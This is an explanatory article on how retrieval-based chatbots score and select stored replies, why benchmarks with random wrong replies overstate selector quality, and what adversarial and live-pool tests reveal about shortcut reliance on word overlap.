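# Robustness of dialogue response retrieval to superficial text changes, and why it matters for deployed chatbots

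## How a retrieval-based chatbot chooses a reply and how the choice is scored

A retrieval-based chatbot answers a user by choosing from a store of existing replies, whereas a generative chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answer word by word. A company's staff may write the stored replies for the chatbot, or they may come from old conversations between people. At each turn, a model scores some of the stored replies against the conversation so far, and the chatbot sends the one with the highest score. These models can be fragile. A typo may change a score when it shouldn't, and adding "not" may wrongly leave the score the same. Anyone judging whether such a chatbot is fit to release needs to know how it chooses replies and what the published accuracy figures measure.

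*On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (Lowe, Serban and colleagues, 2016) describes two advantages of building a chatbot that chooses its replies. The replies are fluent because people wrote them, and the builder can set hard limits on what the system can say, for instance to keep out offensive replies. Large products used this method, including Alibaba's shopping assistant AliMe Assist and Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, according to *Multi-hop Selector Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Yuan, Lv and colleagues, 2019).

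As of 2026, large language models write most chatbot answers, but stored replies are still used where someone must approve the wording. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on patient-support chatbots in the EU, points out that developers of scripted systems can have every reply clinically validated in advance, though these systems choose replies by fixed rules rather than with a learned model. Microsoft describes an agent template for its customer service software that uses AI to match a customer's question to an article and then returns the approved text verbatim; the template is not yet available for download. Stored replies are also used in semantic caches, which reuse an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, and in voice assistants that play a short ready-made reply while preparing the main one.

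Approving replies in advance does not guarantee correct answers, because the reviewer does not see the question each reply will follow. "No, the warranty does not cover that" is true only after some questions, so a chatbot can still give wrong answers if it chooses poorly among carefully checked replies.

### One turn, from message to reply

The *context* is the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. A *candidate* is a stored reply the system could send next, and the *candidate pool* is the set of candidates it chooses from at one turn. The *selector* scores each candidate against the context and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers usually call the selector a response selection model.

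*Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes how a chatbot chooses a reply, from the user's message to the response. The system takes the user's latest message and adds five keywords from the earlier turns, favouring words that are frequent in this conversation and rare elsewhere. It sends the expanded message to an ordinary search index, which returns a pool of candidate replies (ten in the paper's test). The selector then scores each candidate against the whole context, and the chatbot sends the highest-scoring one.

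The selector is needed because the latest message is often not enough to choose a good reply. In one example, a chatbot has announced a drum class and the user asks whether the first lesson is free. "What lessons do you want?" would be a natural answer to that message alone, but it makes no sense to someone who has just been discussing drums.

The selector can only choose from the replies the search step finds. Wu and colleagues' search found at least one acceptable reply for only 667 of 1,000 test contexts. For the other 333, every candidate was wrong, so a pipeline that always sends the top candidate would have sent a wrong reply.

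Later systems replace the keyword search with a neural one. In *CORE*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a fast model to pull 100 candidates from a store of 120,000 technical-support messages and a slower one to rescore them, which took 188 milliseconds per case. The system ranked the reply a person had sent first in 12.9% of cases, compared with 8.8% when a standard keyword search supplied the 100 candidates. Both numbers understate how often the system found something usable, since a store that large must contain many sensible replies besides the one on record. Accuracy figures also depend heavily on the size and make-up of the pool. When the same slower model had only ten candidates to rank, on a related set of support conversations, it put the recorded reply first 87.4% of the time.

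### Bi-encoder, poly-encoder, cross-encoder

Tao and colleagues' fast model and slow model are examples of two standard designs. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) compared both with their own compromise between the two. All three designs start from a transformer the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards. They differ in when they combine information from the context with information from the candidate.

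A *bi-encoder* turns the context and the candidate into separate vectors (lists of numbers). The score is their dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because a candidate's vector does not depend on the context, the builder can compute the vectors for the whole store in advance, and the chatbot only has to encode the context at run time.

A *cross-encoder* joins the context and the candidate into a single text and runs the transformer over it, so every word of the candidate can interact with every word of the context at every layer. A final linear layer converts the result into a score. The model cannot encode candidates in advance, so it has to run in full for each one.

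The *poly-encoder* stores one vector per candidate but represents the context with several (16, 64 or 360 in the experiments). The model combines the context vectors into one, using the candidate's vector to decide how much weight each gets, and the score is again a dot product. The context's representation therefore depends on the candidate, but only through this weighting, which happens at the end and takes little computation.

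| Encoder | Right reply first of 20 (ConvAI2) | Right reply first of 10 (Ubuntu V2) | Time to score 1,000 candidates | Time to score 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 83.6% | 19 ms | 22 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 360 vectors | 86.8% | 85.9% | 57 ms | 88 ms |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 86.5% | 2.6 s | 266 s (estimated) |

These are Humeau and colleagues' best versions, which they pre-trained on Reddit discussions. The times are for a single graphics processor of that period. ConvAI2 consists of small talk between people playing assigned characters, and Ubuntu V2 consists of technical support conversations. The cross-encoder scores about three points higher than the bi-encoder but takes more than a hundred times as long on 1,000 candidates. Systems therefore usually search with a bi-encoder and use a cross-encoder only for the hundred or so candidates that remain.

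A three-point gap is probably weak evidence of how the designs compare on small changes of wording, because the wrong candidates in these tests came from unrelated conversations. The architecture gives some reason to expect a difference. A bi-encoder computes a single vector for the reply without access to the question, so a "not" in the reply can affect the score only through that vector. A cross-encoder can compare the "not" directly with the sentence it contradicts, though whether it learns to do so depends on the training.

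### How a selector learns

The training data comes from recorded conversations, which nobody has to label. For any utterance in a conversation, what came before it is the context, and the utterance itself is the *positive*, the reply that counts as right. The standard method uses *random negatives* as wrong replies, which are utterances drawn at random from other conversations. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) used this method, and *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems* (Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino, 2026) still draws its negatives at random.

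Training then adjusts the model to lower a cross-entropy loss. Write s(c, r) for the score of reply r in context c, r⁺ for the positive and r₁⁻, …, rₙ⁻ for the negatives. In the form that Tao and colleagues give, the loss for one context is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(c,\,r^{+})}}{e^{s(c,\,r^{+})} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(c,\,r_j^{-})}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive reply, with the probabilities of all candidate replies summing to 100%. The loss is near zero when the positive scores far above the negatives, and it grows as the negatives' scores rise relative to its score.

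If the positive scores 5 and each of 32 negatives scores 0, the loss is about 0.20, which leaves little to correct. If one of those negatives is replaced with an on-topic but wrong reply that also scores 5, the loss rises to about 0.79, and training would strongly push their scores apart. Such replies seldom appear when all the negatives are random, so the model can reach a low loss without learning what is wrong with them.

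Many selectors use a simpler variant that classifies each pair of context and reply as right or wrong. The loss for each pair is −[y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g)], where y is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and g is the model's estimated probability that the reply is right. Wu and colleagues trained this way on equal numbers of right and wrong replies.

Accuracy depends somewhat on the number of negatives used in training. A bi-encoder can reuse the right replies to all the other contexts in a training batch as negatives with almost no extra computation. When Humeau and colleagues increased the number of negatives from 31 to 511, the bi-encoder's accuracy on ConvAI2 rose from 81.0% to 83.3%. They could use only 15 to 19 negatives with the cross-encoder because it must process every pair of context and reply from scratch.

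Random sampling also produces some *false negatives*, which are acceptable replies labelled wrong. For example, "Thanks, I'll try that" fits many support conversations. Lowe, Serban and colleagues raised this as a possible limitation of tests built the same way.

### Three measures and their chance levels

A test case consists of a context and a short list of candidates, which the selector puts in order. Take a shop's chatbot and a user who asks, "Can I still change the delivery address?" Suppose that two of the ten candidates are acceptable and that the selector ranks them like this:

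| Rank | Candidate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have changed the delivery address. | No |
| 2 | Yes, please send me the new one. | Yes |
| 3 | Delivery is free for orders over £30. | No |
| 4 | Your delivery will take three days. | No |
| 5 | You can, until the parcel leaves us. | Yes |
| 6–10 | (other replies) | No |

*P@1*, precision at one, measures only whether the top candidate is acceptable. Here it is not, so P@1 is 0. *R10@1*, recall at one among ten candidates, is the fraction of the acceptable replies that the selector ranked first, here 0 out of 2. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked acceptable reply, here 1/2. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this value over all test cases.

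Swapping the top two candidates raises P@1 and the reciprocal rank to 1. R10@1 rises only to 1/2, because only one of the two right replies can be in first place. For a test made up of these two lists, P@1 would be 50%, R10@1 would be 25% and the MRR would be 0.75. When each case has exactly one right reply, P@1 and R10@1 both equal the share of cases in which that reply came first. A right reply in second place still adds to the MRR, although the user sees only the first-place reply, so the MRR can be fairly high even when the chatbot is sending wrong replies.

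None of these numbers means much without the score that a random ordering would get:

| Test format | Where it occurs | Chance that the right reply comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right in 2 | Early Ubuntu tests | 50% |
| 1 right in 5 | Lowe, Serban and colleagues' test of people | 20% |
| 1 right in 10 | Ubuntu, E-commerce | 10% |
| 1 right in 20 | ConvAI2 | 5% |
| 1 right in 100 | A 2019 competition, DSTC7 | 1% |
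| 1 right in 120,000 | The full store in the same competition | under 0.001% |

With one right reply in ten, random ordering also yields an MRR of about 0.29.

The best achievable score is less certain. On the five-candidate test, eight computer science students picked the recorded Ubuntu reply 83.8% of the time, compared with 52.9% for paid online workers who knew little about Ubuntu and 66.2% for a neural selector of the time. Eight people are a small sample, but 100% is probably unrealistic when several replies would be acceptable.

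### The Ubuntu, Douban and E-commerce benchmarks

Most published results concern three datasets. One is the *Ubuntu* corpus of Lowe, Pow and colleagues, which contains 930,000 English conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Each test context usually comes with the real next utterance and nine randomly chosen utterances as negatives. A test with random negatives and unaltered text is a *clean benchmark*.

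*Douban*, which Wu and colleagues built from a Chinese social network, resembles a live system more closely. Their search engine supplied ten candidates for each test context and three people judged every candidate, so a context may have several right replies. The training data still has random negatives. *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *E-commerce* corpus, which holds conversations between customers and staff on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Its wrong replies come from a keyword search in both training and testing. This makes them *hard negatives*, which resemble the context in words or topic, but nobody checked whether some of them would have been acceptable.

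Wu and colleagues report an average of 1.18 acceptable candidates per context for Douban. If that average covers all 1,000 contexts, as the size of the set suggests, then the 667 they kept have about 1.77 each, and choosing a reply at random would give a P@1 of nearly 18%. Random choice would give an R10@1 of 10% regardless of how many candidates are acceptable.

TF-IDF, an old baseline, ranks replies by the distinctive words they share with the context and uses no other information about language. Its R10@1 is 41.0% on Ubuntu, four times the chance level, and 15.9% on E-commerce. On Douban, its P@1 of 18.0% and R10@1 of 9.6% are no better than guessing. Shared words don't help identify the correct reply when a search engine has already filled the pool with replies that share the context's words.

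Stronger models' scores follow a similar order. In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* (2021), Whang, Lee and colleagues trained a BERT cross-encoder that scored 82.0% on Ubuntu and 64.1% on E-commerce, with a P@1 of 44.8% on Douban. The datasets differ in language and subject as well as in their negatives, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the negatives.

### Edits that should change the choice and edits that should not

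A *perturbation* is a small deliberate edit to the context or to a candidate. For example, a customer complains that a parcel is late, and the right reply is "I am sorry that it has not arrived." Changing "not" to "nto" is a *meaning-preserving edit* because any reader will still understand the reply, so the chatbot should still choose it. If "not" becomes "now", the reply is absurd. After such a *meaning-breaking edit*, its score should drop far enough for an acceptable candidate to outrank it.

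Misspelling "not" and reversing it each change a single short word, so a selector cannot handle both edits correctly by reacting to the amount of change. Both need testing, because a selector that ignored short words would pass every test with a misspelt "not" and fail every test with a reversed one.

In ordinary use, text often varies without changing its meaning. The Ubuntu logs are full of typos and different names for the same thing, according to *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015). Yuan and colleagues deliberately added noise by appending one to three random words from the context to every candidate reply in the Ubuntu test. A person would probably still have picked the same reply in most cases, but the scores of two selectors not built on BERT dropped. Wu and colleagues' selector fell from 72.6% to 66.2% with one extra word and to 57.1% with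 three. Yuan and colleagues' own model, which filters out irrelevant parts of the context, fell from 80.0% to 64.6% with three.

Wu and colleagues' error analysis includes an example of the opposite fault. In a conversation about running shoes, one speaker says he will not buy a pair because it is a fake, and the other asks whether that is his only reason. The selector gave a high score to the reply "It is not a fake. I just worry about the date of manufacture." This reply is fluent and on topic, but it contradicts what the same speaker has just said.

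## Why a high benchmark score can hide a poor selector

A selector can put the right reply first in more than 80% of Ubuntu test cases and still rank an on-topic but senseless reply above a good one. This happens because the wrong replies in most benchmarks are too easy to reject. The argument has four steps:

1. A random negative comes from another conversation, so it rarely shares the context's topic.
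2. The right reply usually does share it, and often repeats some of the context's words. Counting shared words is therefore enough to find the right reply in many cases.
3. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss on the training data. Relying on shared words lowers it, so the selector learns to rely on them.
4. The benchmark's wrong replies are random too, so a selector that relies on shared words gets a high score.

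Researchers call this kind of surface feature a *shortcut* because it predicts the right answer in the training data but not once the selector is deployed. It fails on a *flawed candidate*, a hard negative that reads fluently but does not fit the conversation.

### How far word matching goes

*Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which the context is "Do you have a car?" and the random negative is "I play tennis". The two sentences have no related words, so a system can reject the reply without understanding either one.

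Sato and colleagues also measured how much the choice of wrong replies affects scores. Their test set has 1,019 contexts, each with one right reply and three wrong ones. The wrong replies share content words with the right one, and five people rated each wrong reply so that any acceptable ones could be removed. In one case, a tourist shows a passer-by which camera button to press. The right reply is "Do I have to focus it?" and one of the wrong ones is "Do not lose your focus!" TF-IDF, a baseline that only compares distinctive words, picked the right reply 46.1% of the time. When the wrong replies were swapped for random ones, its accuracy rose to 67.1%. The contexts and right replies stayed the same, so the choice of wrong replies accounts for the whole difference. TF-IDF still beat the 25% chance level on the harder version, probably because those wrong replies resembled the right reply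 more than they resembled the context.

In *MuTual*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) almost completely removed the advantage of word matching. They adapted English listening exams for Chinese students into conversations with four candidate replies, all on topic. They encouraged the people writing the wrong replies to copy phrases from the context, so about 11% of the words in a wrong reply also occur in the context, compared with about 10% in a right one. TF-IDF scored 27.9%, hardly better than guessing. On Ubuntu, TF-IDF scored 41.0%, slightly better even than a simple recurrent network, which scored 40.3% and was one of the neural selectors that Lowe, Pow and colleagues tested in 2015.

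The first step of the argument describes only a tendency, which is weaker in a narrow domain. Lowe, Serban and colleagues point out that random Ubuntu messages can resemble the right reply, especially to a reader who does not know the terminology, because they all concern the same operating system. The same would apply to a shop's chatbot if its stored replies were all about orders and deliveries.

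### A worked example

Jaccard overlap is a simple measure of shared words. It divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose that the user's last message is "It's freezing cold today".

| Candidate | Type | Shared words | Distinct words in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, today is cold enough for a coat | Right | today, cold | 10 | 0.20 |
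| Yes, it's way too hot today | Flawed | it's, today | 8 | 0.25 |
| The bus leaves at nine | Random | none | 9 | 0 |

A selector that used only word overlap would pass the clean test, where the right reply competes with the reply about the bus timetable, but it would fail if the pool also included the flawed candidate. The word "hot" makes that candidate wrong, but the overlap score treats it the same as "way" and "too", because the message contains none of the three.

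Neural selectors are less crude because they can learn that "coat" goes with "cold" although the words differ. But "hot" is also about weather, so a selector that had only learned to match topics could make the same mistake.

The loss from the previous section shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose a selector's score is the overlap multiplied by a weight, training can adjust only this weight, and the right reply above competes with 32 negatives.

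| Weight on overlap | Loss with 32 random negatives | Loss with 31 random negatives and the flawed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 2.58 |

With random negatives alone, doubling the weight removes nearly all of the remaining loss, so training will increase the weight. If the flawed candidate is among the negatives, doubling the weight increases the loss, and training would have to use another feature, such as the contradiction between "hot" and "cold", to reduce it. A real selector has millions of adjustable weights and can combine many features, but training does little to teach it the harder ones when the loss is already close to zero.

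*Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a conversation from the E-commerce corpus, comparing a random wrong reply with several that a language model generated. The random reply had nothing to do with the conversation and was easy to reject. The generated replies did not fit either, but they repeated phrases from the conversation, such as "shipping address", and a selector trained on the original data tended to accept them.

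### Why the benchmark does not expose the shortcut

A high score on the Ubuntu test is good evidence that the selector can handle new conversations, but not that it can handle new kinds of wrong replies, because the test contains hardly any of them.

In 2015, Lowe, Pow and colleagues proposed choosing false replies that resemble the true one, so that a model could no longer do well by picking the reply that shares the most words with the context. Ten years later, some researchers still used the original set-up. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) tests on Ubuntu with one, two or five random false replies, and *A Multi-view Discourse Framework for Integrating Semantic and Syntactic Features* (2025) also labels random Ubuntu replies as incorrect.

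Randomly drawn wrong replies can also make comparisons between systems unreliable. Sato and colleagues ranked ten reply-writing systems by how well they picked the right reply, and compared this ranking with one based on human ratings of the replies they wrote. They repeated this with 100 test sets that differed only in the random draw of wrong replies. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 across these sets, with an average of 0.43. With their own hand-checked wrong replies, it was 0.48. Ten systems are too few to show that the hand-checked set ranks systems better, but the wide range is a good reason not to trust a ranking from a single random draw.

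### Copying an utterance into the candidates

The most direct evidence that trained selectors use the shortcut comes from adding text from the context to the candidate replies. Yuan and colleagues began with a selector's error on a conversation from the E-commerce corpus. A customer buying nuts asks for a discount, hears about coupons, and then asks how many nut clips come with the order. The right reply is "One clip for every package." Wu and colleagues' selector gave this reply a score of 0.832, but gave 0.925 to a reply offering a coupon. A later selector, the Deep Attention Matching network (DAM), made the same mistake, with scores of 0.854 and 0.947. Yuan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the coupon reply sharing more words with the earlier turns.

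Adding words to the context lowered the selectors' scores and changed their ranking. DAM was 4.1 points ahead of Wu and colleagues' selector on the clean test but 2.8 points behind it with three added words.

Yuan and colleagues added words to both the right and the wrong replies. Whang and colleagues, who cite this experiment as an inspiration, left the right reply unchanged. They trained their selectors on the ordinary Ubuntu data, then replaced one of the nine wrong replies in each test case with an exact copy of a randomly chosen utterance from the context. The selector had to rank the right reply against this copy and eight random wrong replies.

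| Selector | R10@1, clean | R10@1, with copy | MRR, clean | MRR, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0% | 19.9% | 0.887 | 0.561 |
| BERT, further pre-trained on Ubuntu | 86.2% | 20.3% | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6% | 30.4% | 0.890 | 0.614 |
| ELECTRA, further pre-trained on Ubuntu | 86.1% | 32.9% | 0.914 | 0.636 |
| Average | 84.2% | 25.9% | 0.902 | 0.596 |

ELECTRA is another transformer of about BERT's size. None of the four selectors uses Whang and colleagues' remedy, a set of extra training tasks that reduces the fall in accuracy but leaves most of it. The paper gives the average fall as 58%, meaning 58 percentage points, which is 69% of the selectors' original accuracy.

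A selector that rejected the eight random negatives and then chose at random between the right reply and the copy would score 50%. BERT scored only 19.9%, so it must have systematically favoured the copy. The MRR supports this. BERT ranked the right reply first in 19.9% of cases, so an MRR of 0.561 is possible only if the right reply came second in at least about 70% of the others. BERT was still good at telling the right reply from the random negatives, and usually only the copy ranked above the right reply.

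In one example, a student asks an adviser which courses to take next semester. BERT gave the true next reply a score of 0.813, probably high enough to outrank random negatives, but it gave 0.993 to an utterance copied from the same conversation.

For someone choosing between selectors, a change in their ranking may matter more than the size of the drop in their scores. Further pre-training on Ubuntu text improved BERT by 4.2 points on the clean test but by only 0.4 points on the test with copies. With that pre-training, BERT scored 3.6 points higher than the plain ELECTRA selector on the clean test but about 10 points lower when the candidates included a copy, so a team relying on the clean test would have picked the selector that was more easily misled.

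Whang and colleagues also found that these selectors tended to get worse on the test with copies as training continued. We would expect this from the shortcut argument, because more training on random negatives can make a selector rely more on relatedness even after there is little left to gain on the clean test, just as it increased the weight on overlap in the worked example.

The paper's explanation for BERT's lower scores is its pre-training, before it saw any dialogue. One of BERT's pre-training tasks was to judge whether one passage follows another, and the wrong passages were chosen at random. BERT could therefore do the task largely by detecting a change of topic, which is much the same as what a selector learns from random negatives. ELECTRA instead learned to spot individual words that a smaller model had replaced, which may have made it more sensitive to how words fit together.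 This explanation is plausible but unproven, because BERT and ELECTRA differ in other ways and the paper does not compare two models that differ only in this pre-training task. ELECTRA also ranked the right reply first in less than a third of the cases with copies, so the choice of pre-training can explain only a small part of the problem.

Nobody checked the copied utterances used in the test. Some may have been short messages, such as "ok" or "thanks", that could be acceptable a second time. These would make the drop look somewhat larger than it should, but they are unlikely to account for much of the 58 points.

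### Sensitivity to word and utterance order

A selector that only matched words would give the same score to "the shop will pay you" and "you will pay the shop". Some of the best-known evidence that dialogue models neglect order comes from generative models.

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained such models on normal conversations and scrambled the context only at test time. They measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the words of the recorded reply. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words at each step. On a set of everyday conversations, a small transformer had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words within every utterance of the context raised it by just 0.15, and shuffling the order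 of the utterances raised it by 0.82. In one example, a recurrent network responded to a conversation in a clothes shop with "How much is it?" and gave the same response after the words within every earlier utterance were shuffled.

The recurrent networks were more sensitive to order. Shuffling the words in the same conversations raised their perplexity by about 3, and shuffling the utterances in artificial restaurant-booking conversations raised it from just over 1 to more than 40. Transformers, the family that includes BERT, were therefore the least sensitive to order, although the transformer in this study had only two layers.

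In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) shuffled the utterances in the training conversations. They tested whether the models' internal representations held the information needed for eight tasks, such as detecting a contradiction or a user's intent. Average accuracy differed by at most 2 points between models trained on ordered and on shuffled conversations, and perplexity on normally ordered conversations differed by less than 2 points on average. Some of the tasks involve only a single question or request, so the order of turns is irrelevant to them, which weakens the result.

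These findings do not apply directly to selectors. A generative model is trained to predict the recorded reply, without any wrong replies, so random negatives cannot cause its insensitivity. The method does apply, since anyone can scramble a context and check whether a selector's ranking changes. The findings are also a warning that a model can fit conversations well while using little more than which words are present.

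Models that work like cross-encoders provide closer evidence. Cui and colleagues shuffled the utterances in the MuTual contexts and found that the accuracy of a selector based on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, dropped by only 3.8%. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and two of its relatives on six yes-or-no language tasks, four of which involve comparing two texts. They shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that the models had classified correctly. On five of the tasks, between 75% and 90% of the answers stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. On the tasks with two texts, parts of the models matched similar words across the pair regardless of position.

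On the sixth task, recognising ungrammatical sentences, accuracy fell to 50.7%, so these models can evidently use word order when a task requires it. They probably make little use of it on the other tasks because of what they were trained on. This supports the same explanation for selectors, which are trained with random negatives that can usually be rejected without using word order.

### Would a rule against copies be enough?

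A builder might object that a chatbot can easily pass the copied-utterance test by discarding any candidate identical to an earlier utterance. Some software already does this. ParlAI's *Transformer*, a documentation page for an open-source dialogue toolkit, lists an option that stops ranking models from repeating earlier utterances. It is on by default because many models "score repeats highly".

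This is a valid objection to the headline figure. Removing the copy from Whang and colleagues' test leaves the right reply and eight random negatives, so BERT would again score at least 82.0%, except when the right reply is itself a repeat. The 19.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed chatbot would send a wrong reply.

But the rule removes only the most obvious replies that exploit the shortcut, and the selector still depends on it. None of these wrong replies is a copy:

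| Situation | Wrong reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The user says it is freezing cold | "Yes, it's way too hot today" | Contradicts the user |
| A customer asks how many nut clips come with an order | An offer of a coupon | Returns to an earlier topic |
| A parent tells a child to stop playing computer games | "You are to be finished very soon." | Refers to the wrong person |
| A diner praises a restaurant | "I'm sorry that you don't have a good time." | Mistakes the speaker's attitude |

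The third example is from Sato and colleagues, whose right reply is "Mom, I'll be finished soon." The fourth is from MuTual.

A stricter rule could reject every candidate whose overlap with the context is above some limit. In the worked example, a limit between 0.20 and 0.25 would remove the flawed candidate and keep the right one. But any limit low enough to remove the flawed candidate would also remove "Yes, very cold today", a sensible reply whose overlap with the message is 0.33. Even the simple rule against exact repeats can remove the right reply. If a user asks for the opening hours a second time, the right reply may be the one the chatbot has already sent.

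MuTual gives some idea of how hard it is to select a reply even when copies are not the problem. BERT put the right reply first in 64.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 71.3%, compared with 93.8% for three language-processing experts. Both models had trained on MuTual's own on-topic wrong replies, so selectors trained only on random negatives would probably do worse. Wu and colleagues' older selector scored 29.9% after training on MuTual, compared with 72.6% on Ubuntu. Part of this gap may be due to the amount of training data, since MuTual has fewer than 9,000 examples and the Ubuntu training set has a million pairs.

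MuTual has its own shortcut. When Cui and colleagues removed the context, RoBERTa still picked the right reply 43.7% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The wording of the candidates must therefore contain clues to some of the answers. Any selection test is worth running once without the context, even if all its wrong replies are on topic.

*An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* (2021) reports that deployed selectors often give the top score to a wrong reply that shares many words with the context or is close to it in meaning.

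## Testing on the candidates a live system retrieves

In a deployed chatbot, most of the wrong replies that the selector has to reject are on topic. The first search picks candidates that resemble the context in their words or their vectors, so it discards the off-topic replies that make a clean benchmark easy and keeps those hardest to tell from a right reply. In *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*, Kijong Han and colleagues at the South Korean company Kakao Enterprise argue that a real system therefore has flawed candidates in its pool almost every time it chooses.

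Suppose each of ten candidates independently has a 20% chance of being flawed. The chance that none is flawed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 89% of pools would contain at least one flawed candidate.

The number of flawed candidates also matters, because the right reply has to outrank all of them. If the selector ranks it above any one flawed candidate with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, it beats k of them with probability pᵏ:

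| Flawed candidates in the pool | Right reply beats all, p = 90% | Right reply beats all, p = 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 9 | 39% | 83% |

The comparisons are not independent, since they all involve the same right reply, and a right reply with a high score tends to beat every rival at once. The Ubuntu results of Wu and colleagues show roughly how much this helps. Their selector ranked the right reply above a single random negative 92.6% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would have ranked the right reply above all nine negatives about 50% of the time, but it did so 72.6% of the time. With five flawed candidates and p = 90%, the right reply would probably beat all five between 59% and 90% of the time.

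Passing more candidates to the selector can therefore make its results worse. *BRIGHT+* (2025), a study of document search, found that a small cross-encoder did worse when it re-sorted the top 100 passages than when it re-sorted only the top ten. Re-sorting the top 100 was also worse than keeping the search engine's order.

### Seven kinds of error from service logs

Han and colleagues sorted the frequent wrong replies in the logs of an internal Korean-language service into seven types. Five annotators then wrote 200 conversations, each with two right replies and several wrong ones of these types, and experts reviewed them. Each test case pairs one right reply with one wrong reply, and the selector passes if it scores the right one higher. The 2,220 cases contain only 1,110 distinct wrong replies, because each wrong reply is paired with both right replies.

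The baseline selector was a BERT cross-encoder. Its training data consisted of 500,000 pairs of context and reply, half of them with a random negative. The team trained it ten times and reported the average results:

| Error type | Situation | Wrong reply | Cases | Right reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A hungry speaker is asked what they want to eat | "I'm hungry" | 400 | 12.9% |
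| Negation | A speaker says that it is freezing cold | "Yes, indeed. It's not that cold today." | 454 | 36.1% |
| Lexical contradiction | A speaker says that it is freezing cold | "Yes, indeed. It's way too hot out today." | 254 | 41.1% |
| Tense | A speaker still wants to see a film that the other has seen | "You really enjoyed it." | 158 | 41.8% |
| Interrogative word | A speaker says that Jennie, whom they saw today, looks pretty | "Who's so pretty?" | 236 | 46.1% |
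| Topic | A speaker says that it is sunny and warm | "Bring your umbrella with you." | 344 | 50.7% |
| Subject and object | A fan of the band BTS praises its songs | "Thanks", as if for a personal compliment | 374 | 55.0% |

Across all the cases, the selector preferred the right reply 39.4% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

The selector does by far the worst on repetition, which is consistent with the copied-utterance test on Ubuntu. A rule against exact repeats would handle those 400 cases, but the selector still averages only about 45% on the other six types. In the negation example, the wrong reply is not a copy, but it repeats the word "cold" and stays on topic, so the selector favours it through the same shortcut.

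The results by type are a poor guide to how often each error occurs in use, because the annotators wrote the wrong replies to expose known weaknesses and chose how many of each type to write. Some of the errors also depend on the language. Korean speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, so a selector has to infer who is praising whom, whereas English pronouns usually make this explicit. A team working in another language would do better to draw up its own list of errors from its own logs.

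### The live test and the random-pick rate

Han and colleagues also built a test that simulates the deployed system. They took contexts from held-out conversations and from the service logs, and for each one used a bi-encoder to find the ten most similar utterances in their whole corpus. Three annotators judged whether each of the ten made sense as a reply. The test has 549 of these candidate pools, and 44% of the candidates were acceptable.

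The selector's P@1 was 86.4% on the clean test and 36.2% on the live test. It would be wrong to read this as a simple 50-point loss, because the tests differ in the number of candidates and in the share that are right. A fairer comparison sets each score against the *random-pick rate*, the P@1 that choosing a candidate at random would achieve. The last column of the table rescales the scores so that 0 means no better than a random pick and 100 means always right:

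| Test | Candidates per case | Random pick | Selector's P@1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10, one right | 10% | 86.4% | 85 |
| Adversarial | 2, one right | 50% | 39.4% | −21 |
| Live | 10, about 4.4 acceptable | 44% | 36.2% | −14 |

On both hard tests, the selector did worse than a random pick, which would be right 50% and 44% of the time. The paper doesn't state these rates, but they follow from the proportions of right and wrong replies it gives. It presents the live test as evidence that selectors which resist adversarial cases also do better in use. That may be true, but even the best of its training remedies scored 47.2% and 40.4%, still below a random pick.

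Chance is unlikely to explain the live result. With 549 pools, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and the gap is almost eight. The score is also somewhat inflated, because the team saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on the live test itself.

The labels are a weaker point. The paper counts a reply as acceptable if "more than two" of the three annotators thought it sensible, which literally means all three but may have been meant as at least two. A stricter rule would lower both the selector's score and the random-pick rate, so the rule alone seems unlikely to put the selector below chance.

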